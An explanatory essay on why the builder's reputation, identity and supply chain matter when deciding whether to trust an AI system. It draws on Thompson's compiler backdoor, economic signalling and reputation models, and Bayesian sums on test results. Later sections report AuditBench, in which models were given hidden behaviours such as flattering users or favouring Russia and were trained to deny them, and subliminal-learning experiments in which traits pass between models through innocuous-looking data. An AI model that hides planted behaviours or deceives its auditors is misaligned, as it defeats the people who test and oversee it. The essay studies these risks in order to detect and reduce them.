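# Team reputation, builder identity and supply-chain transparency as reasons to trust an AI system

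## What tests show and what knowing the builder adds

People deciding whether to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually begin with capability tests, which measure what the finished system does on chosen tasks and include tests of harmful behaviour. Many also ask who the builder is, how it has behaved and what it made the system from. The builder is the organisation, and the people in it, that trained or assembled the system and can change it. The answers are trust signals, observable facts that a person uses to judge a quality they cannot observe directly. How much weight such facts deserve alongside a test is an old question in computer security, and its best-known treatment predates today's AI by decades.

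Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Unix co-creator's Turing Award lecture, describes a back door that nobody could find by reading source code. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the binary that a machine runs. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each new version has to be compiled by an older one. Thompson first altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login command, the resulting program accepted both the user's real password and one that Thompson knew. Anybody reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted the extra lines from the source. After that, compiling the clean source still produced a compromised compiler.

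Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The lecture's subtitle is more tentative: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." He gave no method for identifying those people, and he joked that companies employing people like him were a particular worry. Testing the login program would not have helped much, because it behaves normally for every password except one, which a tester would have to guess. This is a hidden defect, meaning a harmful property, accidental or planted, that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal.

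David Wheeler's 2009 dissertation demonstrated a partial defense against Thompson's trick for compilers. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's published source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The final output should be bit-for-bit identical to the binary that people have been using. If it is, the source accurately describes the binary, though somebody still has to read the source and judge the people who wrote it. The buyer of an AI system can seldom run an equivalent check, because it would require the training data, the training code and enough computing power to repeat the training.

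### Trust, trustworthiness and what a test can reach

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* separates the two because people can trust a careless supplier or distrust a careful one. Writers on AI often confuse them, and *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes this in software engineering research. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers in that field who measure trust by how often programmers accept an assistant's suggestions. A programmer in a hurry may accept code that they do not trust, and a higher acceptance rate is good only if the code is worth accepting. Buyers should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the real quality of the system, because too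 much trust leads to misuse and too little leaves a useful system idle.

Trust based on good evidence can still be miscalibrated. Philosophers call trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. Baltes and colleagues give an example of trust that is justified but not well-grounded, in which someone reasonably believes reports of excellent performance that turn out to be forgeries.

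Philosophers also disagree about whether people can trust an AI system or only rely on it. When an alarm clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed but isn't betrayed, because only a person can betray someone. Some philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI, since current systems have no emotions and nobody can hold them responsible. Others adapt the concept of trust to fit AI. A buyer can leave much of this unresolved, because the organisation behind the system makes promises and can break them.

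To judge whether such an organisation is trustworthy, we can use a model that the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 and that is now common in psychology. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and they give three grounds for it. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who relies on you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. These grounds can vary separately, so a brilliant engineer may still be dishonest.

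A hospital choosing software to summarise patient notes might narrow the choice to two systems that score equally on the same tests. One comes from a developer the hospital knows, and the other from a new firm that does not name its base model, the general model that it trained further to make its product.

The scores are good evidence of ability, at least on notes like those in the tests, but poor evidence of the other two grounds. Running the finished system today cannot show whether the firm will tell the hospital if its engineers find, six months after the sale, that summaries sometimes drop a drug allergy. Nor can it show whether the firm will switch to a cheaper base model without notice, or keep patients' notes that it promised to delete. Still, a test of harmful behaviour gives some hint of how much care the builder took, and a record of competent engineering is evidence of ability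 in the cases that the test left out. It therefore makes sense to combine evidence about the builder with a test result, which Bayes' rule allows.

The hospital can have reason to trust a company without assuming that the company feels kindly towards it. The philosopher Russell Hardin, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, held that trustworthy people look after your interests because they want their relationship with you to continue. A vendor hoping for a renewed contract has this motive. The encyclopedia's objection is that someone with only this motive can ignore any interest of yours whose neglect you will never discover. A builder that cares only about renewal therefore has good reason to fix the faults that doctors notice, but much less reason to mention the others.

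Knowing the builder matters least when the test closely matches the real use, the system stays fixed afterwards and users can easily catch errors. If the hospital ran an unchanging model on its own machines and a doctor checked every summary against the full notes, it would need to know little about who made the model. But a doctor who rereads the full notes every time gets little benefit from a summary.

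### The layers of an AI supply chain

"The builder" is also rarely a single organisation. An AI supply chain is everything that goes into a system and everything that delivers it to the user. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses an example close to the hospital's, an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation develops the base model, a second adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the adaptation. That makes four contributors, not counting the suppliers of computing power or earlier datasets.

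Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort participants by what they contribute, and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, attach company names to much the same roles. For note-summarising software the layers look roughly like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | What the hospital depends on them for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Platforms and institutions that hold the data; labelling firms such as Scale AI | Accurate examples, lawfully obtained |
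| Chips and computing | Chip designers such as Nvidia; cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services | Capacity to train and run the model |
| Base model | A model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral | General language ability, along with any defect already in the model |
| Later training | The application firm, often on the model provider's computers | Medical vocabulary and a sensible idea of what to keep |
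| Tools and services | Specialist firms that process data or monitor models | Sound preparation and early warning of faults |
| Hosting | A cloud company, or the hospital if it runs the model itself | Confidentiality and continuous service |
| Application | The firm that sells the product | The instructions, safety settings and screens that doctors use |
| Updates | Whoever controls the component that changes | Repairs, and notice of changes |

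Control over later training is more divided than one table row can show. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this training as joint work. The provider contributes the base model and computing, and the downstream firm contributes specialised data and expertise. Each side therefore knows something the other does not. For example, the downstream firm may understand clinical notes very well but not know what text the base model learned from.

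The hospital also cannot recover the missing facts by examining the product. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare a conventional modular product to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and an AI model to a blended soup. Different combinations of ingredients can produce the same behaviour, so it is hard to identify a finished model's components by examining it. The seller may not know them all either, because a firm usually knows which model and data it used directly but knows less about what was used further up the chain. For instance, it might adapt a base model with a dataset that overlaps the model's original training data. The adapted model can then be overconfident on the overlapping material, and the firm would have no particular reason to look for the problem.

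The hospital's equal scores describe the two systems as they were when it tested them, and later updates may change how either one behaves. When a model provider changes its base model, products that depend on it may break or behave unexpectedly, and the firms that sell those products cannot always reverse the effect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a careful assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to examine a company's security, internal uses of AI and decision-making as well as its models, because tests of isolated models miss risks that arise from how the company is run. Their proposal concerns the most capable systems, but a hospital application may well be built on one of those.

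Control of a layer also determines who can put things right. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. If the dropped allergies come from the application's instructions, either of the hospital's two suppliers could repair the fault in its own product. If they come from the base model, the application firm may have to wait for someone else to fix it, or change models and test everything again. Compensation depends on other facts, such as what the contract promises and whether the firm will still exist and be able to pay. With so many contributors, each can plausibly blame another. This can happen even with a well-known developer, since it may also buy its base model from another company.

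### Identity, reputation and transparency

People who say they "know the builder" may mean that they know who it is, how it has behaved, or what it discloses. A builder can be strong on one of these signals and weak on the others.

It can be hard to tell who built an AI system, because the name on a contract often belongs to a reseller. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Their entries include ByteDance reaching OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, and IBM renting OpenAI models when a client's application needs a larger one. The researchers also had to decide whether to count Google DeepMind as its own organisation, as part of Google, or as part of Google's parent Alphabet, and found no answer that suited every purpose. Their map covers about 9,700 actors and seems fairly accurate where it has entries.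 Of 50 relationships that they checked by hand, 45 matched the source in full, four had sources that they could not check, and one had the wrong status. But the entries are concentrated around large model providers, and public documents omit private deals, so the map could miss a new firm's unnamed supplier.

Knowing the builder's name is useful because people can then, for example, check the builder's track record or sue the builder, but the name by itself is no evidence of quality.

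A builder's reputation is what others expect of it based on its past conduct. It is informative only to the extent that the builder's past work resembles the present purchase. If the known developer had supplied dependable billing software for years, the hospital would have evidence of its integrity, because it answers the telephone and honours its contracts, but little evidence that it can build software to summarise clinical notes. The people responsible for that record may also have since left. The record also covers only the layers that the developer controls, and competing builders can share a supplier. Cen and colleagues list Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta as companies that have all used Scale AI to prepare or label training data. Their separate reputations would not protect a buyer from a labelling fault common to all four.

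Transparency is what the builder discloses about the system and its own practices, including the base model, data sources, test results, changes since the last version, and perhaps a bill of materials that lists components and their suppliers. A firm can publish all of this without a track record, and being famous does not ensure that it will. But disclosures can be false, or too technical for the reader to assess. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable systems, partly because builders have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential and partly because outsiders need experts to interpret the rest. They recommend independent auditors with access to private information. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some stake in that recommendation, but a hospital with no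 machine-learning staff would still struggle to interpret what a builder discloses.

The hospital's choice is easy to misread because it combines these signals. The new firm has no reputation, which is different from having a bad one. Separately, the firm has not said which base model it uses, though it could do so at any time. If it did, and the hospital could confirm the answer, the hospital would learn which organisation built the largest component and could look up that organisation's record. The hospital would still know nothing about how the new firm behaves when its own work goes wrong.

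## Economic theory: when a good name is a reason to trust

A hospital that has never dealt with a firm can still ask what the firm stands to gain by behaving well. Economists have studied this question since 1970, usually with used cars, insurance or job applicants in mind. Their models can show when careful work is more profitable than careless work, though not whether a particular seller is honest. The result depends on a few quantities that vary a great deal between AI products, such as how often faults are discovered.

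### Hidden quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) described a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average. In his numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to be sold. But if the price is 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Other prices fail in the same way, because halving the price also halves the average quality, so no car sells. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its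 field.

AI buyers are better off than Akerlof's car buyers in one respect, since they can run capability tests. That leaves the qualities that tests cannot reach, such as whether a builder will report a fault that it finds after the sale. If two systems have equal scores and one builder has spent heavily on these other qualities, it cannot charge for them and its rival can undercut it. Tests may even make this part of the problem worse, because a builder that earns money from scores has a reason to move engineers away from everything else. (Researchers have since run a laboratory market with good and bad AI systems to see how buyers choose.)

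How long the problem lasts depends on what the buyer learns from using the product. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can judge by inspection, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Car repair is a standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that owners still worry about this after paying the bill.

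Software that summarises patient notes has qualities of all three kinds. A hospital can check before buying whether the software opens the right files, and will know within weeks whether doctors find the summaries readable. But it may never know whether the vendor deleted the notes as promised, or how many omissions went unnoticed. A vendor can therefore earn a reputation for readable summaries without that reputation showing whether it deletes data.

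### Signals and what they cost

Sellers of good products can try to prove their quality. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows that this works only if the signal costs bad sellers more than good ones. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but a year of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everybody else, the more productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't enrol, and employers can tell the two groups apart by their schooling. If schooling cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

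A published safety policy does little to distinguish careful builders from careless ones if it consists of general intentions, because a careless builder can easily write the same document. It is more informative if it commits the builder to something outsiders can check, such as publishing a specified test before each release. A careful builder would have run the test anyway, while a careless one must either pay for it or visibly break its word. The policy becomes less informative if the builder can quietly rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

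An outside audit usually costs careful and careless builders the same fee, so it can separate them only if careful builders are more likely to pass. Suppose a certificate brings in 10 in extra sales, the audit costs 3, and careful builders pass nine times in ten while careless ones pass one time in five. A careful builder expects to gain 6 by applying and a careless one to lose 1, so only careful builders apply. If a lenient auditor passes careless builders three times in five, they expect to gain 3 and apply too. Buyers therefore need to know how often the auditor fails applicants, which a list of the builders that passed does not show.

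An advertising campaign for a brand costs the same whoever buys it, but a builder recovers the money over many years only if its customers return. Akerlof made a related point, that a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by refusing to buy anything else that carries the name. Both arguments depend on customers discovering that they have reason to be disappointed. A famous name is therefore decent evidence that a product is pleasant to use, but much weaker evidence about credence qualities, which customers cannot easily judge even after using the product.

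Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies Spence's condition to AI agents that hire one another for parts of a job. A provider, the agent being hired, knows whether it is reliable, but a caller, the agent hiring it, sees only its advertisement. In the protocols that agents now use, an advertisement lists skills and has no field for how often the agent succeeds. A provider earns more when callers believe it is more reliable, and g is the extra amount an unreliable provider would earn by passing as reliable. As long as claims are free, the unreliable provider copies whatever the reliable one says. Callers then treat every provider as average, and no provider gains by paying to become reliable.

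Mittal's remedy is a credential that is harder for unreliable providers to get. One example is an attestation, here a signed statement by a named party that it ran a particular test on the agent and got a particular result. If reliable providers can get the credential for free, it separates the two types when an unreliable provider would have to spend more than g to get it. In Mittal's simulation, reliable providers succeeded 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, and half the providers invested in reliability at the start. With free claims, that share fell almost to zero within a few rounds. With a credential that cost 1.5 times g to fake, it settled at 58%. The simulation used no actual AI models, and Mittal says it only illustrates the proofs.

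The result assumes that some tasks have checkable answers that capable agents produce more cheaply than incapable ones, and that an agent's identity lasts long enough for callers to build up a history. Mittal concedes that an attester can choose its tests in a biased way without fabricating anything. A provider can also replace the model behind an advertisement after the test, so Mittal proposes that a version change should cancel the earlier evidence.

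### How much a good name can guarantee

A builder can send a signal once, but it has to resist cheating many times to keep a good name. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that when no court or other third party enforces a seller's promises, the seller keeps them if cheating would cost it more in future profits than it saves now. Carl Shapiro applied similar reasoning to product quality in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A simple version of this argument is easy to derive for an AI builder.

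Let π be the profit per period that a good name earns, beyond what the builder would earn without one. Cutting corners once, perhaps by skipping a round of safety testing, saves c. With probability q, buyers find out before the next period and never trust the builder again. Profit that arrives next period is worth δ times as much as profit today, profit in two periods is worth δ² times as much, and so on. The future profits from a good name are then worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π + …, which adds up to δπ/(1−δ). A builder that cuts corners expects to lose q times this sum, so it stays careful if

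c ≤ q·δ·π/(1−δ)

A builder that plans to cut corners every period until someone notices faces the same limit. Mittal gives a nearly identical expression for agents that overstate their abilities.

| Profit per period from a good name (π) | Weight on the next period (δ) | Chance that buyers find out (q) | Largest saving the builder will turn down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
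| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 45 |

Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers must pay more than the cost of careful work for the builder to earn this profit. If competition drives the price down to cost, the profit π is zero and the builder has nothing to lose. A very low bid should therefore worry the hospital even if the bidder has an excellent record. Shapiro's analysis explains why newcomers cannot charge the premium at once. If they could, a disgraced builder could reopen under another name and keep charging it. Buyers therefore have to pay unknown firms less for a while, which is hard on honest newcomers.

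The condition also gives the hospital a reason, unrelated to skill, to prefer an established supplier. If the hospital already buys its billing software from the developer and would cancel that contract too after a scandal over the notes, π includes the billing profits, and the developer has more to lose than a firm with one product.

Mistaken blame considerably weakens a builder's reason to be careful, and it is likely when several suppliers contribute to one system. Suppose that buyers wrongly blame a careful builder in one period out of five. With π = 10, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the limit then falls from 45 to just under 10, because careful work protects the builder less and a good name that it may lose through bad luck is worth less to keep. Records that show which supplier caused a fault therefore give each supplier a better reason to be careful, as well as helping with repairs.

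Reputation works least well against faults that nobody can detect. When q falls from 0.5 to 0.05, buyers would have to pay ten times the premium to restore the original limit, and when q is zero no premium is large enough. Delayed exposure has a similar but milder effect. If exposure comes ten periods later than in the first row of the table, the limit drops from 45 to about 16, and a manager who expects to have left by then may ignore it. Buyers who care about hidden defects do better to raise q, for instance by paying for inspections or insisting on access to incident records, than to pay extra for a famous name.

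In a race, a developer that expects the market to be settled within a year gives little weight to later periods, which lowers δ. Skipping a test gains it a month's lead as well as saving the cost of the test, which raises c. The winner may also expect enormous profits, which should raise π and make a developer more careful, but only if those profits depend on its good name. If customers will have to buy from the winner whatever they think of it, the profits are not part of π.

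The formula also leaves out the harm that a fault does to other people. In the first row of the table, the builder's good name is worth 90 in future profits, and cutting corners puts half of that, 45, at risk. The builder will therefore skip a precaution that costs 60, even if it would prevent 1,000 in damage to patients. Legal liability helps, but only up to what the firm owns. If a court could also take assets worth 200 whenever the fault came to light, the most the builder would spend on a precaution would rise to 145, even if the possible damage were a million. A good name therefore protects reasonably well against ordinary bad workmanship but poorly against disasters, which is one reason to want rules or compulsory insurance for them.

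### When silence is bad news

Buyers can also learn from what a seller leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose builders' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each builder can prove its own quality at no cost, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every builder stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so any builder above 50 would earn more by proving its quality. The builders still silent would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would prove theirs too. This continues until only the worst builders have nothing to gain from proving their quality, so buyers are right to assume the worst about any builder that stays silent.

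The result is nearly the opposite of Akerlof's because his car owners could claim that their cars were good but couldn't prove it. A builder is in the same position if buyers can't confirm which base model it used, so its answer means little.

Even when quality can be proved, a builder may have innocent reasons to stay silent. If disclosure costs 10 in the example above, every builder below 20 stays silent, and a silent builder is worth 10 on average instead of 0. The cost can be indirect, since a list of training data may help a competitor or a claimant in a copyright case even if the data is good. Builders may also not know their own quality. If half of them didn't, and buyers could not tell which half, a silent builder would be worth about 41, not far below the overall average of 50. Builders also lose nothing by staying silent if buyers never ask.

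Different gaps in a disclosure therefore deserve different reactions from the hospital. The new firm must know which base model it licensed, and it could probably show the contract in confidence, so a refusal to answer should count heavily against it unless the contract requires secrecy. The firm may not know what data went into the base model, so the hospital would learn more by asking what the firm did to find out.

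### Names that can change hands

The reputation condition treats the builder as a single, lasting decision-maker, but companies change owners and lose staff. Steven Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name. Customers see the name's record but not who owns it now, and owners can sell the name when they leave. In the model, good names sell for a price, and incompetent owners buy some of them. If customers believed that only competent people owned good names, an incompetent owner could buy one and immediately charge more, so incompetent owners would bid for them too.

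One advantage of a market in names is that it gives owners who are about to retire a reason to stay careful. They would normally have little reason, because δ is close to zero for somebody with no next period. If they can sell the name, though, damaging it lowers the sale price. Tadelis's *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002) found that, in such a market, old owners have as much incentive to work hard as young ones, although good names still sometimes end up with less able owners.

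A company's reputation and a team's reputation are therefore separate evidence. The company's good name gives whoever controls it something to lose, including a new owner who paid for it. It is evidence of skill only while the people who earned it are still doing the work. Engineers take their own reputations to their next employer, so a buyer may find the relevant experience at a company with an unfamiliar name. Customers in Tadelis's model are misled because company names are sold in secret. Buyers can reduce this risk by requiring notice when ownership or key staff change. Changes of ownership among AI companies in 2026 made this precaution more pressing.

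### Models of developers, users and watchdogs

Several recent papers model AI developers and users with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever strategy is earning more instead of calculating the best one. These models help show who might supply the q in the reputation condition. Their numbers are illustrative, and the papers below all share many of the same researchers, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

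*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who check AI systems themselves. Developers build either safe or unsafe systems, and users decide over ten rounds whether to adopt and whether to pay for a check. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every round and leave if the system proves unsafe. A fourth group starts by checking but, after three good rounds, checks only a quarter of the time. The researchers define trust as this reduced checking. A fifth group gives up on checking after repeated bad rounds. In the main example, a user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 from each adoption and pays either 0.5 to build safely or a penalty for building unsafely.

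With a penalty of 0.1, a developer facing users who always adopt earns 3.9 per round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. Facing users who check, it still earns 3.5 by being safe but only 0.39 by being unsafe, because they leave after one round. If everybody is willing to try the system, these payoffs imply that an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one only if more than about 89% of users never check. But each user would rather leave the checking to others. In the simulations, developers became safe when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When a check reduced it by 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles, and when a check reduced it by 1, developers turned unsafe and users left.

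Bashir and colleagues find three possible stable outcomes, in which users reject unsafe systems, adopt unsafe systems, or adopt safe ones. Adoption of safe systems is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The model assumes that a check reveals for certain whether a system is safe, which a hidden defect prevents. It also assumes that each developer keeps to one strategy for all ten rounds, so none can behave well until users relax and then cut corners. The model may therefore overstate how far a good record justifies trust.

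Users who cannot check an AI system's safety themselves might rely on journalists. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) models users who can always adopt, never adopt, follow free reports that are no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay for investigative reports that are usually right. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 0.4 from each adoption but pays extra to build safely. If every user followed reports that were right 90% of the time, developers would earn more by building safely as long as the extra cost was below 0.32. At 60% accuracy, that limit would fall to 0.08.

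Good reporting supported safe development over a wide range of costs, with no government involved, but the outcome was unstable. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for reports and adopted everything, and unsafe development increased until reports became worth buying again. The outcome also depended on the starting mix of strategies. Of about 1.17 million mixes tried, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting, although a version with small populations and occasional random changes of strategy did escape that state. The result depends on reporters discovering how a product was built before users adopt it, and on their mistakes being random. The paper acknowledges that real outlets are often biased for or against AI.

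It also assumes that somebody will investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators as players who gain from a correct recommendation, lose from a wrong one and pay to investigate. Investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than the share of users who listen, multiplied by the chance that a guess would be wrong and by the difference in payoff between a correct and a wrong recommendation. For example, if guesses are wrong half the time, a correct recommendation earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, then an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only if more than half of users listen. Commentary on a specialised fault in hospital software may never reach that share of users.

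*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a similar problem for regulators. Users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers comply with safety rules or break them, and regulators enforce the rules or save the expense. A regulator receives a payoff of 4 whenever a user adopts, for example through a tax on sales. In the basic version, it receives this payoff whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always does better by not enforcing them. Harsher fines for developers then change nothing, because no regulator imposes them.

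The outcome improves when users adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then earns nothing, while one that spends 0.5 on enforcement keeps 3.5, and the model can settle into enforcement, compliance and trust. If enforcement costs 5, more than the regulator receives, conditional trust does not produce this outcome. It also requires accurate public information about which regulators do their job, and a regulator whose income depends on users' confidence. Many public regulators have fixed budgets and no competitors, so users who distrust one cannot easily switch to another.

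## Technical experiments: what testing the finished system can miss

Nobody can test an AI system on every input it will receive in use, so a capability test always covers only a sample. Suppose the hospital has one of its two candidate systems summarize 300 patient notes, and its doctors find no serious error. If the true failure rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 notes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than about 1% of notes.

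That is useful evidence about common faults but very weak evidence about rare ones. A fault triggered by one note in 100,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in this test, and the hospital would need to test about 300,000 notes for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the hospital summarises 1,000 notes a day, the fault will occur about once every 100 days.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the later work, so 300 notes from one ward are poor evidence about the other wards. They also don't apply to a planted fault like Thompson's back door, which responds only to an input its author chose, and ordinary notes may never contain that input.

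### Combining a test result with evidence about the builder

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change the hospital's mind. Suppose that evidence about the builders leads it to put the chance of a hidden defect at 10% for the new firm's system and 1% for the known developer's. Suppose also that sound systems always pass the test, and that it catches 30% of hidden defects. Out of 1,000 systems like the new firm's, 100 would have a defect and the test would catch 30 of them. That leaves 70 defective systems among the 970 that pass, or 7.2%. For the developer the same sum gives 7 out of 997, or 0.7%. In general, if p is the chance of a defect before the test and t is the share of defects that the test catches, the chance after a pass is

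p(1−t) / [p(1−t) + (1−p)]

If both systems pass a test that catches 99% of defects, the chance of a defect is about 0.11% for the new firm's system and 0.01% for the developer's. The new firm's system is still roughly ten times as likely to be defective, because a pass reduces the odds by the same factor for both. But the difference in probability shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 0.1, so evidence about the builder matters most where tests are weak. It can still matter after a strong test if a defect would be expensive enough. If a defect would cost a million, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is worth about 1,000.

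Real tests for hidden defects are closer to the weak end. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. Using ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used another model to generate many varied texts for the model under investigation to complete, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%.

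| Share of hidden defects that the test catches | New firm (10% before the test) | Known developer (1% before the test) |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (AuditBench, hardest models, average across tools) | 8.0% | 0.78% |
| 35.5% (AuditBench, conversation only) | 6.7% | 0.65% |
| 58.0% (AuditBench, best tool) | 4.5% | 0.42% |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 0.11% | 0.01% |

The AuditBench rows are rough guides. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, so a stronger one might find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Every model in the set had an implanted behaviour, so these success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a problem in a sound system.

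The calculation treats the test as separate from the evidence about the builder, which is a mistake if the builder ran the test. If the hospital chose 1% for the developer partly because of the developer's good published results for this system, and then applied Bayes' rule to those results, it would count them twice.

A pass is also weaker evidence when the builder reports it than when an outsider does. Suppose the test catches 99% of defects, but the new firm would admit to a failure only half the time. The hospital would then hear about only 49.5% of defects, and a reported pass would leave a 5.3% chance of a defect instead of 0.11%. Honest builders have a milder version of this problem, since a team that overlooked a danger while building the system probably didn't write a test for it.

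It is much harder to find a source for figures like 10% and 1%. AuditBench can't supply them, because every model in it has a deliberately planted defect. Incident records leave out defects that nobody has found. A builder's own history is usually too short. If a builder has released 20 comparable systems and no hidden defect has been found, the sampling argument supports a rate below about 14%, and even that assumes somebody would have noticed a defect. The figures are therefore judgements, and careful people could easily disagree about them by a factor of three.

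The hospital may not need an exact figure. Suppose it will accept a 2% chance of a hidden defect after the system passes a test. If the test catches 30% of defects, the hospital has to believe that the chance before testing was below about 2.8%, which is a demanding standard. If the test catches 99%, the chance before testing only has to be below about 67%, so the hospital could buy from a builder it had serious doubts about.

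### Traits that pass from one model to another

The chance of a defect also depends on what went into the system, and some of those inputs leave no obvious sign in the data or the finished system. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

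Builders often train models on text that other models wrote, so this could happen by accident. Anyone inspecting the training data would see only numbers, and anyone testing the student would have to think to ask about animals. A record of which model wrote the data would at least show them where to look.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that traits pass through numbers only when teacher and student share a base model. Some later experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between two model families, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar pattern for letter counting, using a teacher with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model became 16.8 percentage points more accurate after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.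 A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student whose teacher had no special skill.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that the rule has exceptions. They worked mostly with small models of about 160 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any comparison student. Among those students, the chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different architectures, only 14% of students did so, and the typical rise was 2.5 points. Transfer through numbers therefore did not require a shared base model, but sharing one made the effect far stronger.

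The advantage of a shared base model largely disappeared when students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. With this method, the teacher passed on a preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher made from the student's own base model. A buyer therefore can't assume a model is free of another's traits just because the two come from different families.

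Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, and they called it an artefact of that method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found a large difference between training methods. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose whole model was trained. But they found that training the whole model can also pass on the trait, given far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed this too. The effect is therefore probably not just an artefact of LoRA, though the training method matters a great deal.

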